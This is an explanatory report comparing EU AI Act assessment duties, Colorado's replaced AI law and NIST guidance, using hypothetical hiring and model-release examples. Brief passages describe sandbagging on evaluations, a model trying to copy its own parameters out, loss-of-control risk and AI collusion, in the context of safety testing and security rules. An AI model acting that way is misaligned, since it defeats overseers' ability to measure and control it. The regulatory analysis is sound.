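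The company that built the CV ranker also chooses the metric, sets the threshold, accepts the remaining risk and confirms that it did all this properly. National authorities can inspect the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to review them before the system starts ranking applicants. The Commission can require outside assessment for these uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether enough qualified assessors are available.

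Outside assessment already matters more for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. Providers can assess their own biometric systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission writes as a substitute. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to do assessments. AI inside medical devices and similar products goes through the assessment required by the laws covering those products.

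European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. As is usual in EU product law, a provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the legal requirements they cover. For the CV ranker, a good standard could explain how to choose a fairness metric and how large a test should be. A provider can comply without following a standard, but it must then justify each choice itself.

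### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 places a separate duty on some deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to ordinary private employers. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page explains that private firms in areas such as education, healthcare and housing can also perform tasks in the public interest.

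A city council that wants to use an AI system to rank CVs must write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the council must describe how the system fits into its hiring process, how long and how often it will use the system, and which groups the system is likely to affect. The assessment must also cover the specific risks to those groups, how people will oversee the system, and what the council will do if a risk occurs, including how people can complain. The council must send the results to the national market surveillance authority and update the assessment when any of this information changes.

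This can reveal problems that the tool's maker could not know about, such as a local labour market where many applicants have foreign degrees. But Article 27 does not require the council to conclude that the risk is acceptable or to get the authority's approval before going ahead. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article about public-sector deployers, argues that the duty is only a minimum and that national authorities may demand more rigorous scrutiny. By contrast, it considers the duties on providers fully harmonised, so member states could not add to them.

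### Who assesses what in the hiring example

| Who | What they assess | What they need not assess |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the general-purpose model | Systemic risks, under Article 55, if the model is in that class | How fairly the model ranks applicants for a particular job |
| Maker of the CV ranker | Risks of the tool in intended use and foreseeable misuse, and its conformity with the Act | What the model can do in other products |
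| City council that uses the tool | Effects on applicants' fundamental rights | The model's training or design |
| Private employer that uses the tool | Probably data protection risks, under EU privacy law | Fundamental rights under Article 27 |

The tool's maker depends on the company that supplies the general-purpose model, so the Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs. This requirement also applies to suppliers of open-source models, although it is hard to see how a written agreement would work when anyone can download the model anonymously.

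An employer might use an ordinary chatbot instead of the specialised tool to rank the CVs. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the employer probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to carry out the whole Article 9 process. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the terms of use include such a ban, the employer could have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

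### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of the high-risk duties described here applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

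The Commission justified the delay on the grounds that standards, common specifications and guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. It argued that applying the duties on the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified. The recitals adopt this reasoning.

The requirements for Annex III uses do not depend on the technical standards whose absence the Commission cited as a reason for delay. The maker of a CV ranker can check it for discrimination without a standard, and needs no notified body because it assesses the system itself. The Commission's argument is stronger for biometric systems, whose providers must find a notified body when standards are missing. Legislators gave every Annex III use the same delay, so job applicants go without the protection for another 16 months.

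Some job applicants will wait longer for these duties to apply. They cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before then can keep selling the same type and model unchanged. A CV ranker launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely if only private employers use it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption matters less for tools built on general-purpose models if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, which seems plausible but is not settled in the text.

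The Omnibus made smaller changes too:

- Deployers can reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment in the Article 27 assessment.
- Providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, may now also use sensitive data to look for bias, under the same strict conditions.
- Companies must support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Failing to cooperate with a downstream provider, where the Act requires it, can now lead to a fine.

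### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad AI law of any US state in May 2024. Like the EU's AI Act, the law regulated high-risk systems, which it defined by their role in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. But it had the narrower aim of preventing algorithmic discrimination.

Colorado's original law would have required deployers to regularly assess a system's impact, covering its purpose and benefits, the known risks of discrimination, the metrics used to evaluate it and the safeguards. It exempted some employers with fewer than 50 staff, but most larger private employers would have had to assess their hiring tools, which Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not generally require.

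Colorado's legislature first postponed the start of its 2024 AI law from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, and the 2024 law will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

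Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to worries about overregulation, and cites the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The EU institutions agreed on their delay only a week before Polis signed the repeal, so the delay can hardly have been a main cause.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not require impact assessments. The maker of a hiring tool must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and employers must notify applicants that they use it. An employer that rejects someone has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language, and the applicant can ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision, to the extent this is "commercially reasonable". These rights help individuals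 after a bad decision, but the law does not require anyone to check beforehand for a pattern of bad decisions.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, so neither it nor the original act applied in early December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the replacement.

### Harms that don't belong to one use

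*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) summarises a common scholarly criticism of the AI Act, that a system's risk tier depends mainly on whether its purpose is on a list and not on the measured probability and severity of harm. This shortcut is tolerable for software that ranks CVs but poor for a general-purpose model.

Suppose the model inside the CV ranker can also help a beginner attack a power grid. The tool's maker has no reason to test for this, because its customers are recruiters. Article 9 also covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information. The maker could block unrelated requests in its own product, but the same model would still be available through hundreds of others. Each maker could assess its own product carefully without anyone measuring how much the model helps an attacker.

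Assessing each tool separately can miss discrimination when many tools share a model. Five employers might use tools that each have a 1 in 5 chance of wrongly rejecting a particular qualified applicant. If the tools make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 1 in 3,125. If they all rely on the same model and repeat its mistakes, it is 1 in 5. An assessment of any one tool would give the same error rate in both cases.

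Legislators have departed from the purpose-based approach at least once. The new ban on sexual images covers a general image generator if its capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. But legislators added this rule after the images had become widespread, and it covers only two kinds of material. Article 55 instead requires providers of the most advanced models to look for large-scale risks themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes cyber offence and loss of control among its examples of these risks.

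## How the EU requires developers to assess general-purpose models

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties, mostly about information. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also prepare separate documents for companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU usually needs a representative in the EU.

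The maker of a tool that ranks CVs would rely on the second set of documents to learn what the underlying model can and cannot do. But a provider could fulfil all four duties without checking whether its model helps people attack computer networks.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, and assess and mitigate risks from the models' development, release and use. They must also report incidents and provide cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

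The law covers all this in fewer than 200 words and does not specify how much testing is enough. Both sets of duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the details. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, which began in July 2024 and went through three rounds of consultation. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, although its press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), mentions only "over 1,000 stakeholders".

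The final version of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission found the Code adequate, subject to later monitoring and possible changes (Digital Policy Alert summarises the opinion). The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the third chapter, on safety and security, which is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

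For companies that have signed the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. A company that opts out of a chapter can't use the Code to prove compliance with the duties that chapter covers, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

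The Code itself states that adhering to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law. Under Articles 53 and 55, only compliance with harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity, although *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) states that following the Code does too.

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which critics had blamed for the 2023 campaign against binding rules on models, had also signed. Many of the 21 are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter is relevant to only some of them.

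Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code. It called the copyright rules an overreach and argued that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

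### A model with a release date

Suppose a signatory is training its first model with systemic risk, a language model called Heron that can write and run code. On 1 March 2027 the company learns that the training run will cross the compute threshold, and it plans to release Heron on 1 September. If it uses all the time that the Act and the Code allow, its calendar looks like this:

| Latest date | What the company does | Rule behind the date |
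|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notifies the Commission about Heron | Two weeks after learning that the model will meet the threshold |
| 12 April 2027 | Confirms its safety framework | Four weeks after the notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 19 April 2027 | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirming it |
| 1 September 2027 | Finishes the full risk assessment and delivers the Model Report | By the time of release |
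| 22 September 2027 | Delivers the full Model Report, if it first sent an interim one | Up to 15 business days' delay, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith |
| 1 March 2028 | Updates the Model Report | At least every six months for a provider's most capable models |
| 1 September 2028 | Reviews its safety framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |

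### The safety framework

The first document is the Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will manage systemic risk across all its models. Its central part is a set of risk tiers. For cyber offence, the company might choose three:

1. The model saves a trained attacker time on routine work.
2. A person with little training can use the model to break into a network with known, unpatched flaws.
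3. The model can break into a well-defended network without human help.

The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If the company expects Heron to reach the second tier, the third tier meets this condition. The Framework also outlines the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

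The company also sets "trigger points" for quick, often automated tests during development and after release. It might test Heron's hacking ability each time the compute used in training doubles and whenever it gives Heron a new tool. If that ability improves faster than expected, the company has to test more thoroughly or start a full assessment early.

Finally, the Framework assigns responsibility for risk within the company. One way to meet the Code's standard is to have a board committee oversee the process and a senior executive monitor it. That executive must not also run research or product development.

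### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

A full assessment begins with a list of risks, which the company compiles in two ways. It first looks for any systemic risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination and the concentration of power. The company checks whether each possible risk meets the legal definition, and considers how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

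The definition of systemic risk excludes many familiar harms. If five hiring tools share a model and all wrongly reject the same applicant, the harm spreads through many products, as the definition requires. But the harm must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models discriminate too. A provider could therefore reasonably leave this risk off its list.

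Four risks must be on the list of every provider:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence, where the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically or writing the code to exploit them.
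- Harmful manipulation, where the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company then writes scenarios for each risk. In one scenario for cyber offence, a criminal gang with little technical skill might use Heron to break into hospitals and lock their records for ransom. In another, a skilled group might run thousands of copies of Heron to search widely used software for unknown flaws. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, and lets the company decide what that means. The company doesn't need to write a separate document for this step, but it must later explain in the Model Report how it identified the risks.

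### Evidence, tests and estimates

For evidence beyond Heron itself, the company can study past attacks on hospitals, interview security experts and look at what competing models can do. The Code requires the company to use this information when designing its tests. If most gangs break in using stolen passwords and unpatched software, the company should test whether Heron helps with those methods, as well as whether it can solve hacking puzzles.

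The evaluations must be at least state of the art. The testers have to draw out as much of the model's capability as a likely attacker could, and give it the tools that customers' products would provide. For Heron, this means testing it in software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. The testers also need appropriate access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well.

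One method the Code suggests is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Suppose 60 beginners try to break into a copy of a hospital network, half with the model Heron and half with only a search engine. With Heron, 12 of 30 succeed (40%), compared with 3 of 30 without it (10%). In groups this small, the margin of error on the 30-point difference is about 21 points, so the true effect could be as small as 9 points or as large as 51.

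The Code's quality rules address this kind of problem by requiring evaluations to have both internal and external validity. Large enough samples are one sign of internal validity, and other researchers should be able to reproduce the evaluations. External validity means that the results should be informative about the world outside the test. If the copied network has no security staff watching it, for instance, the study may overstate what a gang could do to a real hospital. The company must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release, in case the AI Office asks for it.

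Risk modelling then connects the test results to the scenario. The company works out what each stage of an attack requires and how Heron changes it, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. A simple model for the hospital scenario is:

annual damage = gangs that try × share that succeed × damage per attack

Suppose 20 unskilled gangs a year attempt an attack without Heron and 5% succeed, which gives one successful attack. Suppose also that the fourfold improvement in the study carries over to real attacks, so that 20% succeed using Heron without safeguards, and that the number of gangs rises to 60 because attacks are easier. That gives 12 successful attacks a year, 11 more than before. If each causes €5 million in damage, Heron adds €55 million a year. If its safeguards prevent nine in ten of the additional attacks, the added damage falls to €5.5 million.

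All of these figures are invented. In practice, the number of gangs would probably be the least reliable, because no test of the model can show how many people will decide to become criminals. The Code doesn't require numbers, so a company may instead rate a risk as "moderate" or describe it as unlikely but high-impact. This avoids false precision but makes it hard for the AI Office to see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

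### Mitigations

The company compares its estimate with the acceptance criteria in its own Framework, leaving a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, starting again with identifying the risks.

The company could train Heron to refuse requests for help with attacks, filter its outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. It could also limit the strongest hacking abilities to vetted security firms, which need them to find flaws in their clients' networks. The safeguards must withstand people who try to get around them. If testers find a trick that lets half of the additional hospital attacks through, the estimate above rises from €5.5 million to €27.5 million a year, and the company has to decide again.

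Somebody who steals the model's parameters could remove these safeguards. The company therefore sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to withstand. At a minimum, these include a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They also include insiders, including the AI model itself if it tries to copy its parameters out of the company. The Code lists measures such as encryption, background checks and a register of everywhere the company stores the parameters.

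A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This seems sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### The Model Report and its updates

The findings come together in the Safety and Security Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office. The report on Heron must include:

- a description of the model and the instructions it is meant to follow, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that it receives before a user's first message)
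- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop being valid
- the risk estimates, with a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- all evaluation results that help to explain the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
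- the safeguards and their limitations
- available reports from outside evaluators
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

Requiring random samples is clever because a company can summarise a test favourably. If an official can read what happened in the test, it is harder for the company to hide that Heron failed because its software kept crashing.

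The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the company releases the model. If the company uses the 15-day extension, it must still send an interim report without delay, explaining its reasons for going ahead and describing any important changes in the wider risk landscape.

The public sees much less. The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues requires companies to publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and lets them remove commercially sensitive information, so an outside researcher may be unable to check the estimate for hospital attacks.

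After release, the company monitors how people use Heron and gives some independent researchers free access to it. It must update the report whenever it has good reason to think its justification no longer holds. The reason could be a serious incident or near miss, a new tool, more computation at run time, or better tests that cast doubt on the old results. If the company itself makes the change, for example by letting Heron control a web browser, it must finish any necessary reassessment before customers get the new version. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

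### Whether the guidance is specific enough

Kyrychenko and colleagues argue that AI rules in the EU and elsewhere give detailed structures for risk assessment but too little guidance on carrying it out. The Code is easy to misread, and they do so themselves when they describe its trigger points as fixed compute thresholds. Each company chooses its own trigger points and may base them on time, user access or something else.

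The same problem affects the choice of tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out that the law names broad risks but not the evaluations that would give meaningful evidence of them. They assigned 19 public benchmarks to the Code's four compulsory risks and tested 18 models. They also reworded the benchmark questions and placed them in simulated jobs, with documents and some pressure to finish the task. Models' safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers counted only the worst answer to each item instead of averaging the answers.

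Part of this drop is arithmetic, because the lowest of several scores can never be above their average. A human rater also found that 17% of a sample of the altered questions no longer tested the same harm. Even so, a company that wanted a reassuring result could get one by reporting the average.

Emmerson and colleagues also let users combine a model's safety score *s* with a measure of its capability *c*, both out of 100:

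combined score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *w* is the weight on capability, and a higher combined score is better. For example, a capable model that usually refuses harmful requests might have *s* = 70 and *c* = 60, while a weak one that refuses less often might have *s* = 50 and *c* = 20. With *w* at zero, the capable model looks safer, by 70 to 50. With *w* at one half, the weak model looks safer, by about 63 to 53. The Code lets the provider choose *w*, and that choice can change which model looks riskier. The index mainly measures how a model responds to harmful requests, so it can't replace an uplift study, which measures how much a model's answers help an attacker.

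*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the AI Act, the law behind the Code, builds uncertainty into the concept of systemic risk instead of resolving it. Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, says that many of the most important provisions on general-purpose AI have "more than one reasonable interpretation".

The drafters deliberately left room for judgement. The Code's recitals say that finding the best methods is still an "evolving challenge". They ask companies to interpret each measure in light of its aim, so that the chapter stays relevant as AI develops. A compulsory list of hacking tests would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement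 so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

This defence works better for test methods than for the conclusions drawn from them. The Code specifies precisely who gets which document and when. But two companies could run the same uplift study, get the same result, rate the risk differently, and both say they had followed the Code.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents because it assumes that a product has clear limits when it reaches the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between companies. A model's provider cannot foresee every risk that appears once a customer gives the model new tools and uses it in a new setting.

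The main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. At first Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The good result in Anthropic's offices was weak evidence of how Claude would do in another office. A cyber evaluation of Heron could go wrong in the same way if customers connect the model to systems the testers did not think of.

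The Commission says the Act already covers agents. Gardhouse and colleagues quote it as saying that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and will usually count as an AI system. This establishes which rules apply to agents, but not whether those rules work well.

The Code does better on this point than the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the Code requires companies to test models with tools and supporting software, and that its list of possible sources of risk includes collusion between AI systems. New tools can also require a company to update its Model Report. Heron's developer would have to test the integrations it plans and those it knows customers use with similar models. It would miss a dangerous combination that a customer invents later, unless its monitoring detects it. Ordinary failures, such as losing a shop's money, are mostly outside the safety chapter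 because they are not systemic risks.

### Models used inside the company

A company can use a powerful model for months before selling access to it, or never sell access at all. Most duties under the Act depend on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before that point.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing on the market includes internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. If Heron handled the company's customer complaints, it would probably be covered. Recital 97 of the Act makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

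It's less clear whether the duties apply if the company uses Heron only to design its next model. The definition's exclusion for research suggests they do not yet apply, while the limit on the Recital 97 exception suggests they might. The Commission's explanation also concerns models that a provider has built into a system and made available or put into service, which may not describe an experimental model in a laboratory.

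The Code goes further than the Act's definition suggests. Signatories promise to proceed with a model's development or use, including their own use, only if the risks are acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and its recitals state that assessment should continue throughout a model's life, including before release. The company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so the AI Office would have it well before Heron's planned release.

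But the Code requires a full assessment and a Model Report only by the time a model reaches the market. If internal research doesn't count as reaching the market, the company could use Heron to speed up its research for months with only quick tests, unless those tests led it to start a full assessment. The AI Office could argue that the Code's purpose calls for more. A rule requiring a full assessment before major internal use would be more reliable, particularly for companies that don't release their strongest models.

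### Burden and legal authority

The text at least partly supports Meta's complaint that the Code exceeds the Act. The Code covers outside evaluators, forecasts of future models and protection for employees who report risks to the authorities, none of which Article 55 mentions. It also includes an instruction to stop if a company finds a risk unacceptable, which Article 55 does not state explicitly.

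The Code's drafters argue that such measures are needed to assess and mitigate systemic risk properly, and each commitment cites the articles and recitals it rests on. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission found the Code to meet the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. This shows that the Commission thinks the Code covers the duties in those articles, but not that every measure in it is legally necessary. A company that declines to sign can argue that it complies with Article 55 while doing less than the Code requires, and only the EU's Court of Justice can make the final ruling on such a dispute.

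Assessing even one model takes considerable work. The company has to write the Framework, develop scenarios and estimates for at least four risks, run several kinds of evaluation, and write a long report that it may have to revise twice a year. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and suited to their needs, according to IAPP. Meta, one of those stakeholders, disagrees.

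The Code's own exemptions are a better answer. Smaller companies can write less detailed reports, and no company has to repeat an assessment that is still valid. The rules are also lighter for a model no riskier than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios, score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, or have known differences that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of Heron could meet these conditions for all its risks, and the company could then skip the outside evaluation, the public summary and the six-monthly updates.

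## NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. It also publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk, but it cannot use this guidance to fine a company or stop the release of a model. The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it helps companies comply with a law that the European Commission can enforce, while NIST's guidance is not tied to any such law.

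NIST's main documents on AI risk are a general framework from 2023, a supplement on generative AI from 2024, and guidance on the deliberate misuse of powerful models, which was still a draft in December 2026.

### Why guidance without legal force matters

A customer can make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract. If a hospital buys a chatbot on condition that the supplier follows NIST's framework, the supplier would break the contract by ignoring the framework. Dhiman reports that the framework is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement.

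Legislators can also refer to NIST's guidance in laws. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state replaced before it took effect, would have let companies base a defence against alleged violations on compliance with the framework. A Texas law passed in 2025 offers a similar defence and names NIST's supplement on generative AI. Such references give companies a reason to follow the guidance, and legislators don't have to write the technical detail themselves.

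Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal consequences. In its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, asked NIST to keep in mind, before finalising its recommendations, that a regulator might make them compulsory even where developers would find them very hard to carry out.

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which is close to the AI Act's definition. A company that sells in both the United States and the EU can therefore reuse much of its risk analysis, though only the EU requires it.

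### The four functions of the 2023 framework

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations that design, develop or use AI of any kind. It lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI. A system should work reliably, be safe, withstand attacks and failures, protect privacy and treat people fairly. People should also be able to understand its output, and someone should be openly accountable for it. The framework describes results to aim for and mostly leaves the methods to the organisation.

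It divides the work into four functions, each with numbered subcategories. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the supplement on generative AI, repeats the wording of many of them. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records for its doctors:

- Govern concerns the hospital as an organisation. It decides who is responsible for AI risk and how much risk it will tolerate, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and plans how it would retire one safely.
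- Map concerns the setting. The hospital documents what the tool is for, who will use it, where the model's knowledge ends and how doctors will oversee its output. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each effect, good or bad.
- Measure concerns testing. The hospital chooses metrics for the most significant risks first and records any risks it can't measure. Outside assessors, or staff who did not build the tool, take part in regular assessments.
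- Manage concerns the response. The hospital can reduce a risk, transfer it (for example through insurance), avoid it by not using the tool, or accept it.

The hospital would repeat these functions over time. If doctors began using the summaries to decide which patients could go home, the setting would have changed and the earlier estimates might no longer hold.

The steps resemble those in Article 9 of the EU AI Act. But the framework has no list of high-risk uses, so the hospital decides how much effort to put into managing its tool's risks.

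### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. Executive Order 14110 told NIST to write one for generative AI, and NIST published the final version in July 2024. It is usually known as the Generative AI Profile, or by its number, NIST AI 600-1. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

| Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
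| CBRN information or capabilities | People get easier access to knowledge or design tools for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | The model confidently states something false |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | The model produces threats, incitement, or advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | The model leaks personal information or infers it |
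| Environmental impacts | Training and running models uses a lot of energy |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | The model discriminates, works worse for some groups or languages, or gives overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | People trust the system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content spreads at scale |
| Information security | Cyberattacks become easier, and the AI system itself becomes a target |
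| Intellectual property | The model copies protected works or exposes trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | People create synthetic child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of adults without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Nobody can trace or has properly checked the data, models and software from other companies |

This list is much broader than the four risks that the EU Code requires companies to assess. It includes "algorithmic monocultures", such as hiring tools that share a model and repeat its mistakes.

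NIST included only risks for which it had empirical evidence at the time, and left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems". This rule is defensible for a document that ordinary businesses use, but it means the document goes out of date quickly. The part on biological weapons, for example, relies on studies in which language models gave little help beyond what a search engine offers. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have appeared since. NIST did recommend continued monitoring of this risk and expected to revise the Profile.

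The rest of the Profile consists mostly of suggested actions, more than 200 by Dhiman's count. Each action has tags for the risks it addresses and an identifier that shows where it belongs in the framework. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under subcategory 1.3 of Govern. Organisations choose the actions that suit their role, since a hospital that buys a model can't do everything that the model's developer can.

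Some of NIST's suggestions are demanding, such as independent evaluations, protection for employees who report serious dangers, and a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

The Profile's coverage is uneven, however. The public working group that informed it concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from and who changed it). Provenance therefore appears in some unexpected places, such as the subcategory on security and resilience, where NIST suggests surveying users about whether content seems authentic to them.

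### How the Profile treats confabulation

Confabulation is NIST's term for what most people call hallucination. Some commenters had objected that the more common word attributes human traits to software.

According to NIST, language models confabulate because they predict the next word from patterns in their training data, and a likely sentence may be false. Confabulation also covers answers that contradict the user's input or the model's own earlier statements. In NIST's example, a false summary of a patient's information leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The model may also invent reasoning or citations, which make the error more convincing.

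A hospital that followed the actions with this tag might proceed as follows:

1. It compares candidate models on benchmarks and checks the supplier's claims with validated methods. It does not generalise from a few impressive demonstrations.
2. It sets a minimum level of performance for the decision on whether to use the tool (GV-1.3-002).
3. It checks the sources that the summaries cite, both before launch and afterwards (MS-2.5-003).
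4. It evaluates the tool in real working conditions, where records may have missing pages and contradictory notes (MS-4.2-002).
5. It reviews and updates its methods of measuring the risk at regular intervals (GV-4.1-001).

This is a sensible procedure, but the hospital has to choose the minimum level itself, and it could say it had followed the Profile whether it chose a strict level or a loose one. Suppose the tool writes 200 summaries a day. If the hospital allows one serious error in 1,000 summaries, it can expect about one every five days, but if it allows one in 50, it can expect four a day.

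The tags can also mislead. Two actions under Map, comparing a model's output with known facts and using fact-checking techniques, are obvious remedies for confabulation, but NIST tagged both only for information integrity. A hospital that searched for the confabulation tag would miss them.

### Guidance on deliberate misuse

NIST had also set up a US AI Safety Institute, which wrote separate guidance for the developers of powerful models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The first draft came out in July 2024, together with the final Profile, and a longer second draft followed in January 2025.

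The guidance uses Executive Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model was trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition has no compute threshold, and it also covers models that have safeguards.

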